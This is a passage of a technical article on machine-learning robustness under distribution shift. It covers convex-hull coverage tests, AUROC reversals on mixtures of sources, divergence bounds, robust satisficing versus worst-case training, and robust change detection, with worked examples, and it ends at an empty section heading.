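On any mixture of the sources, the two models' risks add up to 0.30, so no mixture can be hard for both models at once. A target on which both models have a risk of 0.19 therefore lies outside the set, although neither model has exceeded its highest source risk. If the source risks were known, establishing this with Hoeffding's inequality at an error probability of 0.025 would take about 1,150 labelled cases.

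If the target lies inside the set, the list of the models' target risks must be a weighted average of the corresponding source lists, with the same weights for every model. Engineers should choose the models and the combination of losses to test before they look at the target labels, because with enough models to choose from, some combination will look impossible by chance.

In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) trained gradient-boosted trees and a random forest on 2015 data to predict people's use of healthcare. The two models had almost the same accuracy on held-out 2015 data, but their accuracies diverged in later years. With 2015 as the only source, the hull contains a single distribution, on which the gap between the models is close to zero. A clear gap in a later year is therefore evidence that the year's distribution lies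 outside the hull, even if one of the models still performs as well as it did in 2015.

In the earlier example, the sum of the two models' losses has a risk of 0.30 on both sources. When the source risks are equal, every mixture of the sources has that same risk, so a target with any other risk lies outside the set. If the seven-year classifier had erred on exactly 12% of cases in each source year, a true error rate of either 0.10 or 0.14 in year 7 would have proved that year 7 was not a mixture of the source years.

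*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends training for equal source risks, which it describes as flattening the "risk plane". The weights in its extrapolated combinations also add up to 1, so when the source risks are equal, those combinations have the same risk. A change in a flattened model's loss thus proves that the target is outside even the extrapolated set. But flattening is also meant to keep the loss steady under some shifts that take the target outside the source hull. For example, the model that learned to recognise digits by shape kept working when the link between colour and label was reversed, so monitoring its loss would have revealed little even though the target was outside the source hull.

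Engineers can also average something other than a model's loss. For example, they could score each case 1 if it has some feature, such as coming from the new scanner, and 0 otherwise. If the true average is exactly zero in every source domain, a single image from that scanner in the target proves that the target lies outside the set. If the engineers know only that none of 2,000 sampled source cases had the feature, its true share could still be as high as 0.18%, at an error probability of 0.025. They would then need to find the feature in clearly more than 0.18% of target cases.

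### Why AUROC breaks the argument

Because AUROC compares pairs of patients, it can be lower on a mixture of hospitals than at any one of them. In the earlier example, it was 1 at each of two hospitals but 0.75 on their equal mixture. A fall from 1 to 0.75 after a change in the mix of patients therefore doesn't show whether the target lies outside the set.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give the general formula for this kind of failure. Suppose a score ranks patients perfectly within each source but places every patient from one source above every patient from the next. If half of the patients are sick in every source, a mixture with weights $q_k$ has an AUROC of

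$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_k q_k^2.$$

For four equally weighted sources this is 0.625, and it approaches 0.5, the value for random guessing, as the number of sources grows.

Different rates of disease make matters worse. Let $A_{gh}$ be the probability that a sick patient from source $g$ outranks a healthy one from source $h$. As the two-group formula in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows, the overall AUROC is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs:

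$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_{g,h}r_g^{+}\,r_h^{-}\,A_{gh},$$

where $r_g^{+}$ is the share of sick patients who come from source $g$ and $r_h^{-}$ the share of healthy patients who come from source $h$. In the two-hospital example, the only pairs ranked wrongly are those with a sick patient from the second hospital and a healthy one from the first. If 90% of patients are sick at the second hospital and 10% at the first, an equal mixture takes 90% of its sick patients from the second and 90% of its healthy ones from the first. Wrong pairs then make up 81% of all pairs, and the AUROC is 0.19. The classifier is perfect at both hospitals and much worse than guessing on their mixture.

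The formula also suggests a valid replacement for the test. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so an AUROC below every $A_{gh}$, including those for pairs from different sources, proves that the target lies outside the set. This test can be very weak. In the hospital example the smallest $A_{gh}$ is zero, so no AUROC can fall below it. Minimising the AUROC over the actual mixtures gives a better lower bound, which is 0.75 when both hospitals have the same rate of disease.

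The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for scoring a language model's uncertainty about its answers, using outputs from four sets of questions. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, they found 66 pairs of methods in which one had the higher AUROC on all four sets but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared once they transformed each method's scores to have about the same distribution on every set. This transformation requires knowing which set a new question belongs to, which engineers may not know when the target is unfamiliar.

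Error rates, Brier scores and squared errors do not have this problem. Ratios of two averages avoid it too, although they are not linear. Suppose 20% of a model's alarms are false at one hospital and 40% at another. In any mixture of the two, the share of false alarms is an average of these figures, weighted by how many alarms each hospital contributes, so it lies between 20% and 40%.

### The least distance that a rise implies

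If the uncertainty set is a ball around the source distribution, the target must lie outside it when the loss rises by more than any distribution in the ball could cause. Equivalently, each rise implies a minimum distance between source and target, and the target lies outside the ball if that minimum exceeds the ball's radius.

For the Wasserstein distance, suppose that moving a case by one unit changes its loss by at most $L$. Such a loss is called Lipschitz with constant $L$. Since cases have to move by $W$ on average to turn the source into the target, the average loss changes by at most $L\times W$, and

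$$W\ \ge\ \frac{R_T(f)-R_S(f)}{L}.$$

If the loss changes by at most 0.5 for each unit on a sensor's scale and the average loss has risen by 1.5, the Wasserstein distance between source and target is at least 3, so the target lies outside a ball of radius 2 around the source. In their work on robust learning under distributional shifts, Li and colleagues give an example where the bound is exact. Every source case has the value 1, and the fitted model's loss on a case with value $z$ is $|1-z|$. The source loss is therefore zero, and the average loss on any target equals its Wasserstein distance from the source.

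Error rates are not Lipschitz, because a case just on the correct side of the decision boundary becomes a mistake after an arbitrarily small move. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) took a classifier with an error rate of 1% and searched for the smallest perturbation that would raise it to 30%. The perturbed cases all lay close to the boundary. If many source cases lie there, even a large rise in error can be produced by a small shift. If labels stay fixed, engineers who know how far the source cases are from the boundary can still calculate a minimum distance between source and target. To raise the error rate by 0.14, at least 14% of cases have to cross the boundary. If the closest 14% are 0.5 units away on average, the distance is at least 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07.

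The chi-squared divergence measures how unevenly the target reweights the source:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

The radius $\rho$ in Duchi and Namkoong's formula is half of this. The change in risk can be written as

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\mathbb E_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)\bigl(\ell-R_P(f)\bigr)\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\operatorname{Var}_P(\ell)}$. Rearranging gives

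$$\chi^2\ \ge\ \frac{\bigl(R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The same rise implies a larger divergence when the source losses vary little. If every source case had the same loss, no reweighting could change the average.

Namkoong and colleagues ask the corresponding question for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They define a model's stability at a threshold $y$ as the smallest divergence from the source at which the expected loss reaches $y$, and they compute it as

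$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda}\bigl\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\bigr\}.$$

The nearest distribution that reaches $y$ multiplies the frequency of each case by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell}$, so high-loss cases become more common. The divergence to that distribution, $I_y(P)$, was proposed for comparing models before deployment, since people find it easier to name an unacceptable loss than a plausible divergence. After deployment, with the observed risk as $y$, it is a lower bound on how far the distribution has moved. It also bounds the effect of chance, because the probability that $n$ independent source cases have an average loss of $y$ or more is at most $e^{-nI_y(P)}$. If a year's true error rate were 0.17, the source limit in the example, the chance of 130 or more mistakes in 500 cases would be at most about three in a million.

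*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) uses a set containing every subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the source data. If the model errs on 11.75% of source cases, a subpopulation with an error rate of 26% can make up at most $0.1175/0.26=45\%$ of them. Year 7 therefore cannot resemble any subpopulation that makes up more than 45% of the source data.

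The table compares year 7 with the pooled source years. The cautious figures use the lower bound of 0.191 for year 7 and an upper bound of 0.133 for the pooled error rate.

| Measure of distance from the pooled source | Least value, observed rates | Least value, cautious bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.076 | 0.013 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.196 | 0.029 |
| Largest factor by which some kind of case became more common | 2.2 | 1.4 |

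These minimum distances are small. Year 4 is inside the hull, but its chi-squared divergence from the pool would be 3 if the four source years had no kinds of case in common. Year 7 is outside the hull but could be closer to the pool than year 4 is. It could also be infinitely far from the pool by all three measures, if it contains even a few cases of a kind that appears in no source year.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also define narrower sets, in which only part of the distribution may change. For example, a set may include changes in how doctors order tests but keep the mix of patients the same. The worst subpopulation then has to match the whole population in the fixed variables, which lowers the ceiling on the loss. A loss above that ceiling proves that something besides test ordering has changed, or that test ordering has changed by more than the chosen share allows.

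## How loss grows as the target moves away from the set

Engineers choose where the boundary of the uncertainty set lies, and a frozen model's loss on a given case is the same wherever they put it. Loss therefore doesn't, in general, behave differently on the two sides of the boundary. This weakens the suggestion by Fries and colleagues that a sharp degradation may show that the target has left the set.

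Suppose an X-ray classifier errs on 12% of images from a hospital's old scanners and on 60% of images from a new type of scanner, which no source year contains. Its error rate in the worst source year was 14%. If a share $s$ of this year's images come from new scanners, the error rate is

$$(1-s)\times0.12+s\times0.60=0.12+0.48s .$$

The year's distribution leaves the source hull with the first image from a new scanner, when the error rate is still about 0.12. The error rate rises linearly with the new scanners' share of images and passes the ceiling of 0.14 when that share reaches about 4%. If the hospital replaces a tenth of its scanners each year, the error rate rises by about 0.05 a year. If it replaces them all over one weekend, the rate jumps by 0.48. How sharply the loss rises therefore depends on how far the distribution moves between two domains and how quickly the loss changes along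 the way.

### The bound for Wasserstein sets

In their work on robust learning under distributional shifts, Li and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the loss can grow outside the set. Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal U_r$ of radius $r$ around the source distribution. They assume that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz with constant $L$ for every model in the class. With high probability, the regret of the worst-case model $\hat f$ on the target then satisfies

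$$R_T(\hat f)-R_T^*\ \le\ L\,d(P_T,\mathcal U_r)+\Lambda_r+(R_S^*-R_T^*)+\text{sampling error}.$$

- **The shift term** is $L$ times the Wasserstein distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set. It is zero for every target inside. If the target is at a distance $W>r$ from the source, its distance to the ball is $W-r$.
- **The penalty** $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the risk of the best source model could rise within the ball. It is zero when the radius is zero, grows with the radius and never exceeds $Lr$.
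- **The difference in difficulty** is the lowest reachable risk on the source minus the lowest on the target. Since $R_T^*$ appears on both sides, it cancels, which leaves a bound on the raw target risk.
- **The sampling error** shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ source cases, even when the data have many dimensions.

The shift term comes from comparing the target with a distribution $Q$ in the set. The model's risk on any such $Q$ is at most the ceiling $B(\hat f)$, and moving cases from $Q$ to the target adds at most $L$ times the distance between the two to the risk. The nearest $Q$ gives the tightest bound. This proof doesn't require the set to be a ball, so it also applies to the source hull if the loss is Lipschitz.

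For example, let $L=0.5$ and $r=2$, with a lowest source risk of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.6, and ignore sampling error. Li and colleagues also give a bound for ordinary training. Their bound for ordinary training has no penalty, but it increases with the target's full distance from the source.

| Distance from source to target | Risk at most, ordinary training | Risk at most, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
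| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 (the boundary) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The worst-case bound is flat up to the boundary and then climbs by 0.5 per unit of distance. It is only an upper limit, so a model would also satisfy it if its risk stayed at 0.8 throughout, or rose from 0.4 to 1.0 inside the ball and then stopped rising. For the risk to reach 2.0, which is 1.0 above the ceiling, the target must be at least two units outside the ball. A steep rise just outside the ball would need a loss that changes more quickly, meaning a larger $L$.

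The comparison with ordinary training also depends on the penalty. If the penalty had been 1.0, its maximum value $Lr$, the two bounds would have been equal everywhere outside the ball, and the worst-case bound would have been higher inside it. Worst-case training improves the guarantee only if the best source model's risk rises more slowly within the ball than the maximum rate $L$.

### Robust satisficing

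The same study compares worst-case training with robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023. Instead of choosing a set, the engineers choose an acceptable loss $\tau$. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ for which

$$R_P(f)\ \le\ \tau+k\,W(P,\hat P_S)\quad\text{for every distribution }P,$$

where $\hat P_S$ is the source sample. The number $k$, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can grow with distance, and there is no boundary at all. If $\tau$ exceeds the lowest possible loss on the sample by $\epsilon$, then $kW+\epsilon$ replaces the shift term and the penalty in the bound. The fragility is at most $L$, and accepting a higher loss on the source can reduce it. Worst-case training thus subtracts the radius from the distance, while satisficing lowers the slope.

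We can compare both bounds with actual losses in the example where every source case has the value 1. A model is now a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and its loss on a case with value $z$ is $|1-xz|$. Worst-case training with a radius of 0.5 gives $x=1$, as ordinary training does. Satisficing with $\epsilon=0.6$ gives $x=0.4$, with a fragility of 0.4. All target cases share one value, given in the first column.

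| Target value | Distance from source | Worst-case loss | Its bound | Satisficing loss | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The worst-case model's loss equals the target's distance from the source throughout. The slope of its bound changes abruptly at 0.5, where the target leaves the ball, but the slope of its loss does not. The satisficing model has a higher loss on the source. Its loss then falls to zero as the target moves from 1 to 2.5, so a loss curve can fall while the distance from the source grows.

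### Assuming too small or too large a shift

Engineers seldom know how far the target will move, so they have to guess the radius $r$. If $W$ is the true distance, satisficing has a smaller shift term than worst-case training when $r/W\le1-k/L$. With a fragility of $k=0.4L$, this holds when $r$ is at most 60% of the true distance. Once $r$ reaches the true distance, only satisficing still has a nonzero shift term.

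Li and colleagues tested this on a stocking problem with two products, each with an average demand of 50. An unsold unit costs 1, while a missed sale costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. With an unrestricted Wasserstein ball, worst-case training on this loss gives the same orders as ordinary training, so the experiment allows only shifts in average demand, which makes its set narrower than the one in the theorem.

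When the methods were given the size of the shift but not its direction, worst-case training generally had lower losses across 500 random directions than satisficing did. Satisficing generally did worse than ordinary training, by a margin that grew with the shift.

The researchers then fixed the true size of the shift at 16, gave both satisficing and worst-case training its direction, and varied the assumed size from a third to four times the true one. Both methods tend to stock more of product 2, because its shortages cost more. When demand rose mainly for product 2, both beat ordinary training even when the assumed size was far too small, and satisficing could beat worst-case training. Worst-case training did better than satisficing when the size was overestimated, but its losses rose again when the assumed size became very large. When demand rose mainly for product 1, the extra stock was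 of the wrong product. Satisficing got worse quickly as the assumed size grew, and worst-case training also got worse under large overestimates.

A larger simulation had ten stores, each with an average demand of 20. Stores could order in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit, move stock between them, or place emergency orders at 30. The true shift had a length of 4, which adds at most about 13 units to a total demand of 200. When the assumed shift was far too small, satisficing had the lowest total cost. When it was too large and the advance price was 5, worst-case training cost much more than either alternative. Its advance orders soon leveled off, and the extra stock saved almost nothing because emergency and transport costs were already close to zero. At an advance price of 20, it ordered more cautiously and could beat satisficing.

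These last two experiments vary the assumed size while the target stays fixed, so they measure the effect of a wrong radius rather than how one frozen model's loss changes as its target crosses a boundary. An older simulation comes closer to measuring the latter. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) trained a rule for choosing among three actions to withstand shifts up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2, then tested it against the worst shifts of various sizes. Its average reward was 0.157 at a divergence of 0.1, 0.117 at 0.2, 0.088 at 0.3 and 0.065 at 0.4, so it declined more slowly outside the set than just inside it. The direction of the shift mattered far more than whether it crossed the boundary, since the worst of 100 random shifts of size 0.4 left a reward of 0.233, compared with 0.065 for the worst possible shift of that size.

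### GUARD as the target leaves the hull

In simulations of GUARD, Xiong and colleagues moved the target away from the sources. The target's relation between input and label was a mixture of the sources' relations plus its own deviation of size $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ a mixture of the sources reproduces the target, and larger values take it further from any mixture. Each of the five sources had 2,000 labelled cases and the target had 200. They measured error as the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the target's best ones, weighted by the spread of the inputs, which for a linear model is its regret.

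One design used five source sites with different nonlinear relations, and no single site was close to the target. It compared GUARD with three other methods: a fit to the target labels alone; source–target mixing, which uses half of the target labels to choose mixture weights; and maximin, the worst-case method based on reward.

| Method | Error at $\alpha=0$ | As $\alpha$ increased |
|---|---|---|
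| GUARD | 0.0099 | rose gradually, nearing the target-only error at about $\alpha=0.5$ |
| Source–target mixing | 0.028 | lost its advantage over target-only at about $\alpha=0.3$ |
| Target labels only | 0.068 | served as the benchmark |
| Maximin | 0.18 | rose to 0.35 |

In the other design, the sources were five successive periods that drifted away from a common starting point, and the target was based on a mixture of the recent ones. GUARD's error was 0.0084 at $\alpha=0$, compared with 0.15 using target labels alone, and it stayed the most accurate method as $\alpha$ grew. In both designs, GUARD's error rose gradually towards the target-only error, and Xiong and colleagues report no abrupt change where the target left the hull.

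Under squared error, loss should rise gradually as the target moves away from the set. At the two source sites, the label is $2x$ and $4x$ plus noise, and the frozen model predicts $3x$. If the target's slope is $b$, the model's regret is $(b-3)^2$, so slopes of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 give regrets of 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. The target leaves the sources' range once $b$ exceeds 4, but the increases in regret (0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) grow evenly through that point.

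In this comparison, however, GUARD had 200 target labels at every value of $\alpha$ and could give more weight to the target's own fit as the sources became less useful. A frozen model without new labels cannot make this adjustment, so its loss could rise much further.

In a separate test, the researchers fitted each method to the current target in the ordered design and then froze the models. They generated 300 future populations for each amount of drift and recorded the worst result. As random drift grew from 0 to 0.3, GUARD's worst result rose from 0.017 to 0.062. When an adversary chose the future populations from a slightly perturbed hull around the current target, GUARD's worst result fell from 0.018 to 0.010, while maximin's rose from 0.042 to 0.059.

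These figures say little about whether raw loss would break at the boundary, because the test subtracts the loss of the current target's best rule, which also gets worse as the population drifts. If $u$ is the error in the fitted coefficients and $v$ is the drift, with the same weighting as before, then

$$\|u-v\|^2-\|v\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\,u\cdot v .$$

The term that grows with the square of the drift cancels, so the measure changes linearly as the target drifts in any fixed direction. It can fall while the raw loss rises.

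### What a steep curve implies about distance

A bound based on total variation distance covers error rates, which the Lipschitz bound does not. For losses between 0 and 1, the target risk exceeds the ceiling by at most the total variation distance from the target to the set. In the seven-year example, year 7's error rate of 0.26 is 0.12 above the highest source rate. If both rates were exact, year 7 would be at least 0.12 from every mixture of the source years in total variation distance. With the cautious bounds of 0.191 for year 7 and 0.170 for the source years, this minimum distance is only 0.021, and neither calculation gives a maximum.

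Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, loss can rise steeply just outside the set. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data they are later applied to, such as credit scores that alter how applicants behave. Their bound for a target outside the set includes a term proportional to the square root of $D$, the target's divergence from the set. For losses between 0 and 1, the same argument limits the rise above the ceiling to $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of up to 0.10, and one of 0.0002 allows up to 0.01. Year 7's excess of 0.12 requires a divergence of at least about 0.029.

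The divergence can also be large when the loss barely rises. If one image in a thousand comes from the new scanner, the divergence is infinite, but those images can raise the error rate by at most 0.001 above the ceiling. The same target can be barely outside the set by another measure.

Some shifts take the target outside the set but cannot raise the loss above the ceiling. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) considers sets that allow only reweightings in a chosen order. Such a set might let patients' weights rise with age but never fall. If patients in their sixties become much more common and those in their seventies rarer, the target is outside the set. The ceiling still holds, though, if the model's risk rises steadily with age and the weights respect the set's other limits. In general, how far the loss can exceed the ceiling depends on how strongly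 the part of the shift that breaks the order is correlated with the part of the risk that breaks it.

### The cost of enlarging the set after an alarm

Enlarging the set after an alarm until it contains the new domain removes the shift term for that domain but raises the penalty for all the others. Li and colleagues warn against always enlarging the radius, because real shifts often do not go in the worst direction. In *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), small to moderate radii performed better on new data, while larger ones gave more reliable results. Extra training data also helped less at large radii, because the extreme values that the method guards against largely determined the portfolio.

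A larger radius does not necessarily restore the guarantee. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that choosing a radius by rule of thumb does not ensure that the set contains the true distribution. A radius just large enough for year 7 may be too small for year 8.

Moving the set may have fewer drawbacks than enlarging it. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that the usual guarantee requires only that the set contain the true distribution with the stated probability, so the set need not be centred on the training sample. If demand has risen steadily, a small ball around a forecast could cover the next period as well as a large ball around old data, though a bad forecast would leave the target outside the small ball.

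Enlarging the set also makes it harder to prove that a later year falls outside it. If the engineers add year 7 to the seven-year classifier's source years and keep the classifier frozen, the highest source error rate rises from 0.14 to 0.26. With 500 labels a year and the same error allowances, the error rate a later year needs to count as uncovered under the maximum-source-loss test then rises from 0.24 to about 0.39.

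In the one-point example, worst-case training gives $x=0$ once the radius exceeds 1, a model that ignores its input. Its loss is 1 on every distribution, so the loss curve stays flat however far the target moves. This includes the source, where the earlier model's loss was zero.

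## What remains unknown when the sources do not cover the target

If a target lies outside the source hull, some bounded function of the data has a higher average on the target than on any source, and therefore than on any mixture of the sources. That function may be unrelated to the model's loss.

*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives a small example of a target that the sources do not cover. One source has values spread evenly from 0 to 2, the other from 2 to 4, and the target from 1 to 3. Suppose a model's loss on a value $x$ is $x/4$. Its risk is 0.25 and 0.75 on the two sources and 0.5 on the target, the same as on an equal mixture of the sources. But no mixture matches the target, because all of the target's values lie between 1 and 3 and only half of any mixture's values do.

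Such a function always exists because the hull is closed and convex, and some plane separates any outside point from a set of that kind. In the space of distributions, a plane corresponds to the average of a function. For functions $g$ with values between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is the total variation distance from the target $P_T$ to the hull:

$$d_{TV}(P_T,\mathcal U_{\text{hull}})=\max_{g}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_T[g]-\max_k\mathbb E_k[g]\Bigr\}.$$

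In the example, this distance is 0.5, and the function that equals 1 between 1 and 3 attains it. A direct test of coverage must find such a function or check many functions at once.

### Fitting a mixture and testing the remainder

*Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Kumar and Rubinfeld, 2019) gives a test for data that fall into $n$ categories. The test distinguishes a target that is a mixture of two sources from one that is at least $\epsilon$ away from every such mixture, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in category probabilities. If the source probabilities are known, the test has three steps.

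1. Take the categories that are at least as common in the first source as in the second, and estimate their combined share of the target.
2. Choose the mixture weight that reproduces this share.
3. Test whether the target is close to the resulting mixture. If it is far away, declare it uncovered.

Dividing the range from 0 to 4 into four equal intervals gives the sources probabilities (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), and the target (0, ½, ½, 0). Half of the target's probability is in the first two intervals, so the fitted weights are equal and the fitted mixture has a probability of ¼ in each interval. The absolute differences between the mixture and the target add up to 1, so the target is well outside the hull.

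The test gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3, and the engineers can bring that probability as close to 1 as they like by repeating the test. Up to a constant factor, it needs $\sqrt n/\epsilon^2$ samples when the source probabilities are known, and $\sqrt n/\epsilon^2+n^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$ when the engineers have only samples from the sources. No test can improve on these sample counts by more than a constant factor.

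These numbers are small compared with $n$, but $n$ grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion categories. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and constants ignored, the test would need about 131,000 samples if the sources are known and 2.8 million if they are not. An X-ray image has far more than a hundred pixels, and a hundred yes-or-no features would require more than $10^{15}$ samples even with known sources.

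Engineers therefore have to compress the data first. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) fits a target's distribution of a summary variable as a mixture of the distributions from three sources, then uses the remaining discrepancy to flag a target the sources do not cover. In its experiments, the fit recovered the true weights when the target was a mixture, and the discrepancy revealed targets that also contained data from elsewhere. If no mixture fits the summary, none fits the full data, but a perfect fit to the summary does not show that the sources cover the target, because something the summary omits may have changed.

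Unlabeled inputs also give only partial information about the target. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) has no target labels, so it chooses the source weights that best approximate the target's inputs and assumes that the labels come from nearly the same mixture. If a new clinical guideline changed the diagnoses but not the patients, the weights would fit the inputs as well as before, and the fit would not reveal the change.

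### Testing averages

A cheaper option is to compare averages instead of whole distributions. Qiao and Tewari (2023), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Algorithm for the Convex Hull Membership Problem*, ask whether a given number $\gamma$ lies between the smallest and largest means of $K$ distributions. Their procedure samples from one distribution at a time and stops when one mean is clearly below $\gamma$ and another clearly above it, or when all of them are clearly on the same side. Its answer is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. For small $\delta$, the expected number of samples is about $\ln(1/\delta)$ times

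$$\frac1{d(\mu_{\min},\gamma)}+\frac1{d(\mu_{\max},\gamma)}\ \text{inside},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K\frac1{d(\mu_k,\gamma)}\ \text{outside},$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions with the two means.

If the four source years' error rates are the true means and $\delta=0.05$, showing that 0.26 lies outside their range requires about 200 labelled source cases, including some from every year. Showing that 0.13 lies inside requires about 7,600, because 0.13 is close to year 4's rate of 0.14. Nine-tenths of those cases come from year 4 and the rest from year 1.

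The procedure assumes $\gamma$ is known, but a target's risk is an estimate. Qiao and Tewari prove optimality only for single averages, and the full solution for lists of averages is still open.

Another difficulty with lists of averages is that four source years give only four points, which span at most three dimensions. If each list has ten averages, the target's point will almost certainly lie at least slightly outside that three-dimensional slice. Real sources therefore almost never cover a target exactly, and a sensitive enough test will flag nearly every target as uncovered.

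Knowing whether the target is *nearly* covered would be more useful, but that is much harder to test. In the simplest case, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues cite, telling a nearly uniform distribution from one that is far from uniform takes on the order of $n/\ln n$ samples, while testing for exact uniformity takes about $\sqrt n$. For thirty yes-or-no features, the figures are roughly 52 million and 33,000.

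### Classifiers that tell source from target

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting a shift in images. One method uses a domain classifier, a model that predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. The method trains the classifier on half of the data from each and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, this accuracy differs from 50% only by chance, so a binomial test can limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

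The null hypothesis here is that the target has the same distribution as the source data, which is a much narrower condition than coverage. The clinic that drew nine-tenths of its patients from South's population is inside the hull, but the test would still raise an alarm given enough images. For example, if a domain classifier labels 60% of South's images and 20% of North's as "target", it labels 56% of the clinic's images that way, compared with 40% of an equal mix of the two hospitals' images, so its accuracy is 58%.

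Following the general fact about separating functions, engineers can fix this by comparing the share of images the classifier labels "target" at the clinic with the share at each hospital, instead of with the share in the pooled sources. The 56% at the clinic is below the 60% at South, so there is no evidence that the clinic is uncovered. At the clinic with the new scanner, the classifier might label 98% of the images "target", against 2% at each hospital. With 500 held-out images from each place, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.92 for the clinic's share and an upper bound of 0.08 for each hospital's. This is the maximum-source-loss test with a different function in place of the loss, and the same proof limits the probability of a false verdict to 5%. Like other monitors that require no labels, it cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to labels.

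The test's power depends on whether the classifier can learn the difference, which takes a lot of data in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) found that kernel and distance-based tests also lose power as dimensions are added, even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant, for example when only one coordinate's mean shifts. In *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), combining several kernels (measures of similarity between cases) slowed this loss but did not stop it.

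Rabanser and colleagues had the most success when they reduced each image to the outputs of a label classifier trained on the source and tested those. They acknowledge that any such reduction maps many inputs to the same output, so one can construct shifts that it hides completely. They consider such shifts very unlikely unless someone creates them deliberately.

### Change detection with uncertainty sets

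When domains arrive in order, engineers can use uncertainty sets inside a changepoint detector. Xie (2022), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, builds one Wasserstein ball around a sample from before the change and another around a sample from after it. The method then finds the least favourable pair, meaning the two distributions, one from each ball, that are hardest to tell apart. With $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ as this pair, the detector is a CUSUM:

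$$S_t=\max(0,S_{t-1})+\ln\frac{\tilde\nu(x_t)}{\tilde\mu(x_t)}.$$

Suppose the set for normal operation contains every error rate up to 0.14 and the set for trouble contains every rate of 0.26 or more. The hardest pair to tell apart is 0.14 and 0.26, so each mistake adds 0.62 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.15. A threshold of $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ keeps the average run length at 10,000 cases or more for every rate in the first set. If the rate rises to 0.26, the alarm takes about 185 cases, and higher rates set it off sooner.

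Under a condition that engineers can check numerically, Xie's detector has the shortest worst-case delay over the two balls, in the limit of long average run lengths. But the guarantee covers only distributions in one ball or the other. An error rate of 0.20 is in neither, and at that rate the sum hardly drifts up or down. Engineers also can't replace the second ball with everything outside the first, because the two sets would touch, the hardest pair to tell apart would be practically identical, and each case would add almost nothing to the sum.

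The method's most serious limit for an uncovered target is that it needs a sample from after the change, and engineers rarely have examples of something that no source contained. In Xie's simulation, the method used 50 values from before a shift in the mean and 50 from after it, and detected the shift sooner than a standard test that had no post-change sample and estimated the new mean as it ran. Larger balls give more protection but lengthen the delay. The least favourable pair assigns probability only to values already in the samples, so engineers must smooth it or group values into bins before using it on new data.

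Later work relaxes parts of this. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) allows several possible changes, each with its own sample. Moushegian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection*, replace densities with their score functions (gradients of the log density), but still require two disjoint sets. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, let the monitor choose among several experiments at each step, and assume that the family of possible changes under each one has a least favourable member. High-dimensional data pose a separate problem because standard methods typically need many more samples than variables, according to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025). Its procedure avoids that requirement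 for normally distributed data.

### Which part changed

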